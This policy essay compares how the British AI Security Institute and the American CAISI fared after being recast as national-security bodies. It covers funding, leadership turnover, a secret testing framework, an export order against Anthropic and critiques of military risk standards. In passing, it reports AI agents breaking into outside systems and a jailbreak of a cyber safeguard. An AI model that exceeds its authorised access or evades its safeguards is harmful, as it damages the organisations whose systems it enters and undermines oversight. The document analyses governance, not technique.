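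By the end of 2026, the two governments differed most in how their leaders' rhetoric compared with who they put in charge of AI work. Burnham warned about AI but left testing with a civilian institute. Trump repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, but in October he put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating federal work on AI.

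## Has the security label brought money, staff and political survival?

A security mandate may have saved the American institute. Within weeks of Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025, its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had left, and Axios reported that planned dismissals at NIST would affect the institute's staff. But in June Lutnick kept the institute open under a new name and told it to look for weapons risks and foreign backdoors.

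This is the best evidence available to people who want governments to treat AI safety as national security. A politician who regards "safety" as an excuse for regulation still wants to know whether a chatbot can help someone make nerve gas. A security mandate could bring other advantages. Finance ministries often spare security spending when budgets are tight. Only people with clearances can judge whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is dangerously accurate, and the Energy Department's laboratories employ many of them. A company may also be more willing to show an unreleased model to officials who are used to keeping secrets.

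The center's survival has other possible explanations. MacKenzie quotes Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who credited support from both parties, industry groups and the public. Companies had reason to want a single office in Washington that would test their models but could not regulate them. The new name itself is a less likely explanation, because the administration had apparently decided to save the office before it dropped "safety" from the title. The office's security duties may have mattered more, since most of them were already in the early draft of the announcement.

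An agency that survives with a narrower mandate may also stop doing the work it was set up to do. Suppose a government that dislikes food inspection keeps its inspectors only on condition that they concentrate on enemy poisoners and imported meat. The laboratories stay open and the staff keep their jobs, but someone who falls ill after drinking milk from a local dairy is no better off than if the office had closed.

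The American center is in a better position than that. It still tests American models under voluntary agreements, and in October 2026 it helped write guidance on loss of control. Keeping a team together also has value, because a later government could widen the mandate in a week but might need years to rebuild the expertise. However, the Associated Press reported in November 2026, in a story carried by ABC News, that the center had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had been asking why since August.

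### What Britain has spent

Britain first funded this work under the name of safety. In April 2023, Sunak's government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute, although the taskforce was then also meant to promote the use of AI. In the institute's founding paper that November, the government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money.

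The institute's first long-term funding settlement after the renaming came in June 2025. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that it would get £240 million of the £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan. That plan was a programme for economic growth, so the money did not come from a defence or intelligence budget.

In October 2025, eight months after Kyle's speech in Munich, his old department published yearly figures that showed no planned growth for the institute (DSIT, 2025). The institute had £66 million for 2025–26 and would have £60 million in each of the next four years, a cut of 9% before inflation. According to a footnote, the money was meant to "maintain current operations". Over the same four years, the department planned to increase its total research budget in real terms. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds speculative science, would go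 from £184 million in 2025–26 to £400 million in 2029–30. DSIT warned that it might move money between years and programmes, so these figures were only a guide.

A flat budget also buys less testing over time because the tests are getting harder to run. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, explains why in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, a longer version of the Associated Press story. Testers used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. But an agent can make a huge mistake on the way to the right result, so testers now have to examine every step it took.

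The Budget of 28 October 2026 improved the institute's prospects. Four days earlier, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) had announced an additional £120 million for its testing, research and work on technical standards. The Treasury did not say over how many years the institute would receive the money, though it did specify three years for a grant to the AI Economics Institute in the same announcement. If the government spreads the £120 million evenly over the three years from 2027–28 to 2029–30, the institute's budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. If it spends everything in one year, the budget will triple to £180 million and then fall back. The plans could change again soon, because HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) schedules the next spending review for 2027.

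The government gave more of the new security money to other bodies than to the institute. *Budget Bytes*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK, counts at least £415 million for AI security, of which the institute's £120 million is about 29%. The largest item is £165 million for protection against biological threats, including a new AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI and Anthropic promised the lab up to £200 million in credits to use their models, twice what the government is spending on the lab. Another £60 million will pay for the first phase of a National Cyber Shield, and £70 million for a centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in important computer systems. According to Professional Security, that centre will be part of the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ.

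*Professional Security* reports a further £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go "rogue". The government is therefore funding work on loss of control under the heading of security. But the new unit may compete with the institute for the few people who know how to examine a misbehaving agent.

### A small American center with no permanent director

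The American center receives $10 million a year, which the Associated Press put at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. That ratio implies a British budget of $80 million, or roughly £60 million, so the AP appears to have used the figure from before the October Budget. If the institute's budget rises to £100 million, the center's will be closer to one-thirteenth of it.

The center's allocation has grown little, if at all, since it took on a security mandate. In March 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, Congress set aside up to $10 million to establish it. The same sum buys less in 2026 after two years of inflation. When Lutnick announced the new name in 2025, Carson had already said that lawmakers still needed to give the center enough resources and authority.

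The center has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns left less than a week after taking the job. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* cites reports that officials forced him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, had been acting chief scientist of the Office of Naval Research and had worked on national security in the White House science office. He resigned in July. The administration did not explain why, but *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then took over as acting head while he looked for a permanent one, and he was still doing both jobs in November.

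If the reports about Burns are right, the center lost its director because of the administration's quarrel with one company. Most people who know how to test the strongest models learned to do so at a handful of companies, so excluding anyone who worked at one that is out of favour leaves few candidates. The British institute has been freer to hire from the companies. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI.

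The Associated Press reported other departures from the center but gave no staff numbers. Narayan's figure for Britain is over a hundred technical experts, but it doesn't show whether the security label helped recruit them. The label may attract people from defence laboratories and put off academics who want to publish, and the two effects could cancel out.

### Did the label bring the money?

The word "security" does not seem to have brought in the British money. After the renaming in February 2025, the government slightly cut the institute's planned budget. The large increase came twenty months after the renaming, following a summer of incidents. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. One agent had broken into an Australian government website.

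The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October, two days before the Treasury's announcement, because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites use. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* adds that Britain took some of its own sites offline as a precaution, though nobody had reported a successful attack.

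The flaws in PHP probably made the spending easier to defend, but they are unlikely to have determined the amount, because two days is very little time to settle a £120 million item in a national budget. The incidents of the summer are a more plausible cause. The industry group techUK had also asked for more money for the institute in its pre-Budget submission, and Britain had a new prime minister, who had given his AI minister a seat at the cabinet table in July.

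A defender of the label could reply that even if a name doesn't bring an office money straight away, it may help the office get funding later, when a threat causes alarm. The Treasury listed the £120 million under "AI Security", alongside cyber defence and biosecurity, in a year when the conflict in the Middle East had raised the government's borrowing costs. It might have left an office that ministers associated with biased hiring software out of that package.

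This is possible, but the record from 2023 makes it less convincing. Sunak's government committed £100 million to the taskforce and then promised the institute years of funding, when both worked under the label of "safety" and no AI agent had broken into anything. In October 2026, *The Straits Times* described the new money as funding for "artificial intelligence safety". After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, an office called the AI Safety Institute would surely have had a strong claim to more money too.

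The American case supports the same conclusion. Both bodies had security mandates, and both governments knew about the same incidents, several of which involved American companies. Yet the center's allocation was still $10 million in November, so a security mandate and a summer of alarming incidents were not enough to increase its funding. The comparison covers only two cases, and Congress works to a different timetable from the Treasury, so an American increase, which OpenAI has requested, could still come. As things stand, the difference in spending has more to do with what each government wanted from its testers than with the security label.

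The label has not guaranteed access to models either. If Kyle chose the word "security" partly to please Washington, it did not protect the institute in September 2026, when the White House wanted American testers to see new models first. The label may even have hurt the institute, since a government that sees a model as a national-security asset has more reason to control which foreigners examine it. British ministers then negotiated with the White House. By 12 October the institute was testing models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

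### When does a smaller share of a larger budget help?

Suppose that a security mandate does bring in more money, but that the office spends a smaller proportion of it on safety. Whether safety work gains depends on which change is larger. Let *s* be the share of the old budget that went to safety and *g* the factor by which the budget grows. Safety work gets more money than before only if its new share is greater than

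*s* / *g*

As a hypothetical example, an office has a budget of 100 and spends 40% of it, or 40, on safety. Its budget then triples to 300, so *g* is 3 and the break-even share is 40% divided by 3, or about 13%. If safety now gets 10% of the budget, it receives 30, a quarter less than before, even though the office's budget has tripled. At 20% it would receive 60, and its supporters should be pleased even though its share has halved.

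In Britain, the effect on any line of research depends heavily on how many years the funding covers, and that number is missing. If the budget rises from £60 million to £100 million, a line of research gets more money as long as it keeps more than 60% of its former share. If the budget triples for one year, a third of its former share is enough to keep its funding level that year. When the budget was cut from £66 million to £60 million, a line of research needed a 10% larger share to keep the same funding. The American center's allocation is about the same as in 2024, so any shift towards comparing Chinese models with American ones has to take money from other work.

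People will disagree about what to count. A test of whether a model can escape from a sealed computer is safety work to one official and cyber defence to another, and neither body publishes a breakdown that would settle the matter. The rule also assumes that the old budget would otherwise have continued. If the American institute faced closure in 2025, the right baseline is zero, and any safety work that survived was a gain. People who think the institute would have closed will judge the bargain much more favourably than those who think Congress and the companies would have saved it.

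Money is also a poor measure of authority, because an institute with a larger budget can find more flaws and still be unable to make anyone fix them. Narayan said in October that Britain's dependence on foreign AI was a question of national security. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replies that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

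The US government has used considerable power over AI in the name of national security. In June 2026 it blocked Anthropic's two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, until Lutnick said that the company had dealt with the government's concerns. But the center has been on the sidelines of some of the administration's biggest decisions about AI, according to NDTV. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software flaws, and named the Commerce Department, but not the center, as a participant.

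The rule also leaves out publication. When testers publish a method for catching a deceptive model, every developer can use it and outside researchers can check it for mistakes. If the testers send their findings only to a few officials, the budget is the same, but far fewer people can act on the work.

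## What happens when security agencies take charge of testing?

From June 2026, the American government made less of its testers' findings public. Between 2 and 12 June, President Trump put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of deciding which models need special review, White House officials told the center to stop publishing its evaluations, and the Commerce Department issued an order that took Anthropic's two newest models offline.

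Until then the center's role had been growing. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that by early May the center had voluntary agreements with all five major American developers and had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. But no law guaranteed its role. White House officials soon told it to take down its announcement of the newest agreements, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* story of 9 June.

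### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The release of Anthropic's Mythos was part of the reason for the order, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). An earlier draft gave the government 90 days to examine a model, but Trump rejected it because he thought it would stifle innovation. On 2 June he signed a version with a 30-day limit.

Section 3 of the White House order gave the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) 60 days to set up a classified testing process and a voluntary framework for developers. Homeland Security was to act through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, and the Department of War through the NSA.

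A company training a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software can ask the government whether the model is a "covered frontier model". Officials measure the model's "advanced cyber capabilities" with secret tests. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as covered, and has to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

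If the model is covered, the company can give officials access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", such as banks or utilities that want to find their own weaknesses first. The company and the government choose these partners together. Because the partners also get access before the public does, the public may wait longer than 30 days.

Under the section's last paragraph, nothing in the section authorizes a compulsory licence or permit for new models. A developer can therefore skip the tests or release a model over officials' objections, but the Brennan Center warns that doing so might bring legal and financial retaliation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, and that the order relied on existing budgets.

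The order doesn't mention the center. The three departments have to consult the director of NIST, the center's parent body, about the design of the process, but the NSA's director doesn't have to consult NIST about the threshold. People familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that some officials were upset because they thought the order had directed a new group to do what the center was already doing. But in October the Reuters report carried by CNA still described the center as playing a role in the framework.

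### What the center stopped publishing

According to the *Journal* story in the Hindustan Times, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration implemented the order. The center kept testing models and advising other agencies. OpenAI, one of its supporters, talked to officials about preserving the center's power.

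The halt was narrower than some later accounts suggest. The guidance on loss of control and the DualChem chemistry tests both came out in October, although Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the center had "stopped publishing its research". The halt on evaluations also had at least one exception, the center's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which came out in July. Officials may have allowed it because the model was foreign and already public. Outsiders did lose the regular series of reports on how particular models perform.

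Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He called the NSA's expertise "world-class" and supported its part in the work, but asked the administration to let the center publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers. He also made a security argument for openness, saying that the center's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

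Budd also read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share test results with developers and researchers. The wording is ambiguous because one sentence covers both the threshold and the sharing of assessments, and the next gives "such a determination" to the director. That phrase more naturally refers to the threshold, but officials could use the other reading to justify keeping results secret.

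### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5, which the company had launched three days earlier. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) describes the letter, which Reuters had seen. Lutnick told Anthropic to suspend exports of both models and to stop foreign nationals from using them, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic said it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone.

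The legal basis was the power of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security to control exports of sensitive technology. The administration said it feared that countries such as China and Russia could use the models for cyberattacks. According to Anthropic, officials believed someone had found a jailbreak for the safeguard that stops Fable from helping attackers find flaws in software. Anthropic replied that, with the jailbreak it had been shown, Fable found only "minor" flaws, which other public models could find too. The restrictions lasted nearly three weeks, until Lutnick said the company had dealt with the government's concerns.

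This order is the clearest candidate for an extraordinary measure among the two governments' actions toward AI developers in this period. The bureau used a power it already had, so the case that it broke a rule is weak. But export controls normally keep goods from leaving a country, and this one also took a commercial product away from Americans. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any compulsory approval of new models. Lutnick did not contradict it, because the disclaimer covers only its own section and does not limit other powers. Still, developers learned that the government could back its voluntary reviews with a compulsory order.

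The measure meets Floyd's test because it applies existing security powers to an issue they had not previously covered. It fits the Copenhagen School's definition less well, because Lutnick's reported reasons were espionage and hacking, not a threat to the nation's survival. Burnham did roughly the reverse in November, using the language of emergency but taking no exceptional step.

It is harder to say whether the order was justified. Under Floyd's conditions, the threat must be real and the measure must be expected to work better than milder options. Anthropic disputed the evidence, and one milder option was to give the company a few days to repair the safeguard. The shutdown also took the models away from hospitals, banks and utilities, which could have used them to find and fix their own weaknesses. A defender of the order could answer that a few days is plenty of time for a foreign intelligence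 service to use a jailbreak, and that officials had to act before they could be certain.

The center's findings might have helped settle the matter. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the center's staff had apparently tested the model days before the shutdown, and that Chris Fall, then its director, received a briefing on the model's abilities. Neither the tests nor the briefing seems to have affected the decision much. Because officials had just halted the center's evaluations, outsiders could not check whether its results supported the order.

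Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor David Sacks. Wiles and Bessent later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. None of the three worked for the armed forces or an intelligence agency. Some suspected a political motive because of Anthropic's quarrel with the Defense Department over military uses of its models, but the administration's allies denied this.

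Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to use "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". The Brennan Center points out that the classified tests could not have been ready by 12 June. The government used its strongest power over a model before it had the process meant to identify dangerous models.

### A framework that the public could not read

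The administration finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It then decided to share the details only with participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that this left other companies, researchers and American allies unsure what the rules were.

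Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites people who had attended White House briefings as saying that a covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. They had seen no clear definition of "state of the art". The framework leaves out open models, even though nobody can recall them after their release. The exclusion makes some sense because many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which would be unlikely to volunteer them to the NSA. But it means that hospitals can learn little about the models that criminals can download from a score that rates a closed model harmless.

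Secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that companies the White House had not briefed would not take part because they didn't know what they would be agreeing to.

On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies to make them disclose the programme's text, participants and legal authority. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group supports rigorous testing of frontier models but argues that the executive branch is now choosing which products companies can release and which customers get them. The claim about releases goes too far because the framework is voluntary, though the order against Anthropic makes it easier to understand. The claim about customers is closer to the text, since the government helps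 to select the trusted partners.

The government answered on 30 October. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms that it declined to hand over key documents, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a post on a small blog, describes the government's list of them. Officials found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld every page. One is the framework itself, which is seven pages long. Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before its release. The earliest message is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so the government was apparently clearing partners before it had finished writing the rules.

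The government cited a draft executive order from May as the programme's legal authority and withheld that too. Its stated grounds were national security, a law on sharing information about cyber threats, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of advice to the president. The national-security exemption applies only to classified material, but TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that a White House spokesperson had earlier defended the secrecy by saying that officials would not "broadcast" material to everyone merely because it was unclassified. The remark suggests that at least some of the material was not classified then.

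### Reporting to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to the Reuters report carried by CNA, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center about six months earlier. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions on AI.

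The Associated Press account a month later is less definite. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Informal reporting is harder to oversee than formal reporting. A congressional committee knows whom to summon if a secretary of commerce rewrites a finding, but it may have no document to request if a White House aide suggests by phone that a finding should wait.

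This differs somewhat from the subordination that critics of the security label usually fear, in which military or intelligence priorities decide what safety work officials do, publish or act on. The NSA does set the threshold for covered models, but the White House controlled publication, and Kratsios and Cairncross are political appointees in civilian offices. The new Super Intelligence Force is also mixed. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists four leaders. Two come from the security side: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The other two run the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office.

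National security still mattered as a justification. The Associated Press paraphrased Amos Toh of the Brennan Center as saying that the appointments of Clayton and Michael showed the administration presenting model safety as a matter for "executive discretion and secrecy". The evidence from 2026 suggests that the national security label gave the president's advisers more control over the testers, and military and intelligence officials somewhat less control than the critics predicted.

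### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Some secrecy protects people. Criminals can learn what to try from a report that a model can break into a certain type of hospital software, and they may read it before the hospitals install a fix. A developer who knows the test questions can train a model to score just below the threshold. Even the list of trusted partners would interest a thief, because it shows who holds a powerful model that nobody else can get.

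Intelligence agencies also know things that civilian testers don't, such as which flaws foreign spies are already using, and that is a good reason to let the NSA help design the tests. It is less clear how much expertise the agencies can spare. The Brennan Center reports that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and that a purge of the NSA's leadership in 2025 could hamper the agency's work on the order.

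These arguments justify hiding the contents of the tests far better than they justify hiding who sets the threshold, how a developer can challenge a decision or what a company must do to become a trusted partner. Honest companies need this information, and an attacker would learn almost nothing from it. Hidden criteria also make favouritism easy. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the choice of partners could become a weapon against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

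The main drawback is the loss of an outside check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. Mistakes are likely, because testers may fail to draw out an ability that a model has. The center and DeepSeek disagreed over how far V4 Pro lagged behind American models, which shows how much can depend on the choice of tests. In that case, readers could at least compare the two sets of results.

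Without published evaluations, there is also no shared baseline. If British testers and the NSA rate the same model differently, academics can't work out why, and a hospital choosing between two products must rely on the developers' claims. Testing bodies in other countries may repeat work the Americans have already done, or miss a danger they have found.

Officials can also tone down findings more easily when nobody outside has read them, and critics of the center's new reporting line fear this will happen. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered the center's findings, though secrecy would make such evidence hard to find. The NSA also has a conflict of interest that health officials fighting AIDS did not have, because it breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones.

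Britain's experience suggests that working with intelligence agencies doesn't require so much secrecy. In September 2025, according to Transformer, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became the UK institute's interim director, and the institute kept publishing. Transformer also found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American center. It is unclear from those reports whether the center found fewer weaknesses or its findings stayed private.

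### Safeguards and their problems

Congress could give testing a permanent civilian home. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House, would write the center's existing role into law and commission a study of moving it out of NIST. A permanent civilian office could work with researchers who lack security clearances, and it would be harder for a hostile administration to close. But civilian departments aren't necessarily impartial. The Commerce Department exists to promote business, which can conflict with safety, and Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving the center to the Department of Energy, War or State for that reason. The order against Anthropic also came from a civilian department.

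Another proposal is to publish by default and black out the dangerous parts, so that officials would have to justify each deletion instead of each release. Budd's request points in this direction, and the Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. But whoever does the blacking out can black out everything. When Protect Democracy asked for records, the government claimed that none of the 60 pages contained a part it could release separately. The rule would work better with a reviewer from outside the agency and a deadline, such as 90 days after the developer fixes the flaw. Some flaws can't be fixed, however, and reports that look harmless individually can reveal a secret when read together.

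Making the testing body independent by law would go further. The Brennan Center notes that only Congress can establish and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them. Congress could give the authority's director a fixed term, so that the president could not replace the director over a quarrel with one company. But passing a law takes time, and a dispute over how far federal rules should override state laws had already stalled the more ambitious Great American AI Act. Independence can also reduce an authority's influence, since people might not read even careful reports from a body far from the president.

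The Federation of American Scientists proposes a quicker form of outside checking. Research centers that the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the evaluation standards, and cleared agencies would keep the final decision. This would add time and expense to a review that lasts at most 30 days, but the federation says the laboratories already have secure buildings, trained staff and contracts with the Defense Department. Because of those contracts, the laboratories don't rely on AI developers for money, but they do rely on the department that contains the NSA.

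The remaining safeguard is to make special powers expire unless legislators renew them. Executive Order 14409 sets many deadlines for starting work but none for ending it, and it requires no report to Congress. With an expiry date, officials would have to justify the powers again, which is close to Floyd's rule that emergency measures should end when the threat does. Legislators might still let powers over AI become permanent, like the counter-terrorism measures that de Londras describes.

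Members of Congress also need to know what they are renewing. The legal protections behind Gold Eagle, the government's programme for sharing reports of software flaws, were due to lapse on 30 September 2026. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the public needed the programme's terms before Congress decided whether to extend the protections. Secret briefings would inform a few members, who could not tell voters what they had heard. A yearly report with a classified annex might be a workable compromise. Its public part could state how many models had crossed the threshold, how long each review took and how often a developer released a model over the government's objections, without helping anyone to attack a computer.

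## Which AI risks does a national-security framing keep, and which does it drop?

Publishing test results only helps with dangers that somebody has tested for, and many critics of the security label fear that it leads to fewer dangers being tested for. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, makes a less familiar complaint. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have used the language of safety to get poorly tested AI into the armed forces faster, and that this makes those forces less secure.

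### The co-option argument

Khlaaf and West begin with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed ways to estimate the danger from reactors and compare it with dangers people already accept. A *risk tolerance* is the amount of risk a society will bear, and a *risk threshold* is the level above which somebody has to act. Starr proposed a ceiling for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of everyday life, and a design target of 0.1 deaths.

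Starr thought that engineers in a democracy should supply such estimates and let the public's representatives decide how much risk is acceptable. According to Khlaaf and West, nobody has made that decision for AI. Companies and safety organisations have used their own judgments instead, and they justify rapid adoption by citing a race with China and speculative threats to human existence.

These groups have also adopted engineers' terms and changed their meanings. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It shows that the system meets a target, but Khlaaf and West complain that Google DeepMind's safety framework also uses it to set the target. Red-teaming traditionally meant staging an attack to see whether an organisation could detect it and respond, but AI developers use the word for probing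 a model for harmful answers.

The new meanings of terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" allow general tests to replace specific ones. Aviation regulators approve an aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft, not for vehicles in general. High scores on exam questions are likewise weak evidence of how a model will perform inside a system that selects targets. But an officer who reads that a model has a safety case and has been red-teamed may assume that it met the usual military standard, and approve it.

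Khlaaf and West argue that commercial models can bring new weaknesses into the military networks that use them, because an attacker may tamper with training data or extract sensitive information from the finished model. A country that rushes to adopt AI for the sake of national security may therefore become easier to attack. They also fear that looser military standards will spread to civilian systems such as energy and policing.

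The charge of lowering the standards for weapons fits companies that sell models to armed forces better than it fits everyone who worries about loss of control. Many of the people who worry want AI development to slow down, and some campaign for a law against superintelligence. They may have helped make AI sound powerful enough to be worth racing for, but that is a weaker charge.

### How a looser threshold changes a decision

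The American armed forces have used their own method to rate such risks for decades. Khlaaf and West cite the Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, as an example of military practice. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* dates the standard's current issue to September 2023.

Engineers rate each hazard twice. Severity runs from negligible to catastrophic, which includes any death or a loss of at least $10 million. Probability runs from frequent to improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. The two ratings together give a risk level:

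| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A risk's level determines who may accept it. According to *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference presentation (Rodriguez, 2012), the service's acquisition executive must approve a High risk, while the program's manager can accept a Medium one.

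Suppose the army is buying a gun that uses AI to recognise and shoot down drones, but that the gun might mistake a friendly helicopter for a drone. The helicopter's crew would die, so the severity is catastrophic. The engineers expect the mistake to happen at some point in the gun's life, so its probability is "occasional" and the risk is High. The acquisition executive has to accept that risk before anyone uses the gun, and a representative of the troops has to agree. The executive might well refuse until the gun has a better sensor.

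Suppose the developer produces excellent scores on a general image-recognition test, and the engineers change their rating to "improbable". The risk falls to Medium, so the program manager, who is under pressure to deliver on time, can accept it without involving the executive or the troops' representative, even though the gun is as likely to hit a helicopter as before.

In this example, the engineers kept the threshold but required weaker evidence that a risk fell below it. The threshold can also change, because the standard lets parts of the department approve their own versions of the table. A version that rated occasional, catastrophic risks as Medium would leave the same decision to the program manager.

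The standard gives some protection against a convenient estimate of probability. Engineers can't rate software by severity and probability alone, since they have no historical data on how often a new program will fail. They must also consider how much control it has. If the gun can fire before anyone has time to intervene, they have to analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. This would be difficult for an AI gun, because nobody can read a neural network's weights the way a programmer reads code. If the team doesn't finish the analysis, it has to record the risk as High, and the program manager must either pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

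MIL-STD-882E requires a named official to accept a known danger before anyone is exposed to it, though this falls far short of the democratic deliberation that Khlaaf and West want. The standard defines an acceptable risk as one that the responsible official is willing to accept, and it allows for cost, schedule and military need.

### The Pentagon's preference for speed

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) sent its commanders an AI strategy aimed at "Military AI Dominance". In it, department head Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. He also listed test and evaluation among the barriers to AI that "we are blowing up", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Officials were to report monthly on how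 fast they were deploying AI. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that this measures success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability.

Hegseth's strategy fits the outcome that Khlaaf and West predicted, but it is weaker evidence for their explanation. He said openly that speed mattered more, rather than using the vocabulary of safety to make the systems look safe. He could have said this even if nobody had redefined "safety case".

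AI Now had already raised a similar concern about Britain. In a statement on the renaming of the UK institute, Khlaaf (2025) partly welcomed the change, because an institute working with the defence laboratory might investigate the weaknesses of commercial models in military use. But she warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would clear these systems before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry. That independence would be hard to achieve because the institute can examine models only when companies give it access.

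The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's main published record, has chapters on agents, safeguards and open models, but none on military systems. The institute may test those privately, so the report doesn't settle whether she was right to worry.

### The case for a narrow mandate

Supporters of the security label can reply that a small office should concentrate on the most serious dangers it can measure. A cyberattack on a hospital network or a new biological weapon could kill many people, and testers can find out whether a model would help someone create either. The AI Security Institute had evaluated more than 30 advanced models by December 2025 and reported that the best had far surpassed PhD-level expertise in chemistry and biology. An office that tried to cover every social effect of AI might have produced fewer results.

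This reply also answers part of the co-option argument. A safety case assumes a particular use, but a public chatbot has millions of users and no single purpose. To learn whether it would help a poisoner, testers have to examine its general abilities. Khlaaf and West accept that careful safety thinking can make such tests more useful. Their objection is much stronger when officials use the results to approve a model for the battlefield, since a low score on bomb-making doesn't show that a drone gun is safe for helicopters.

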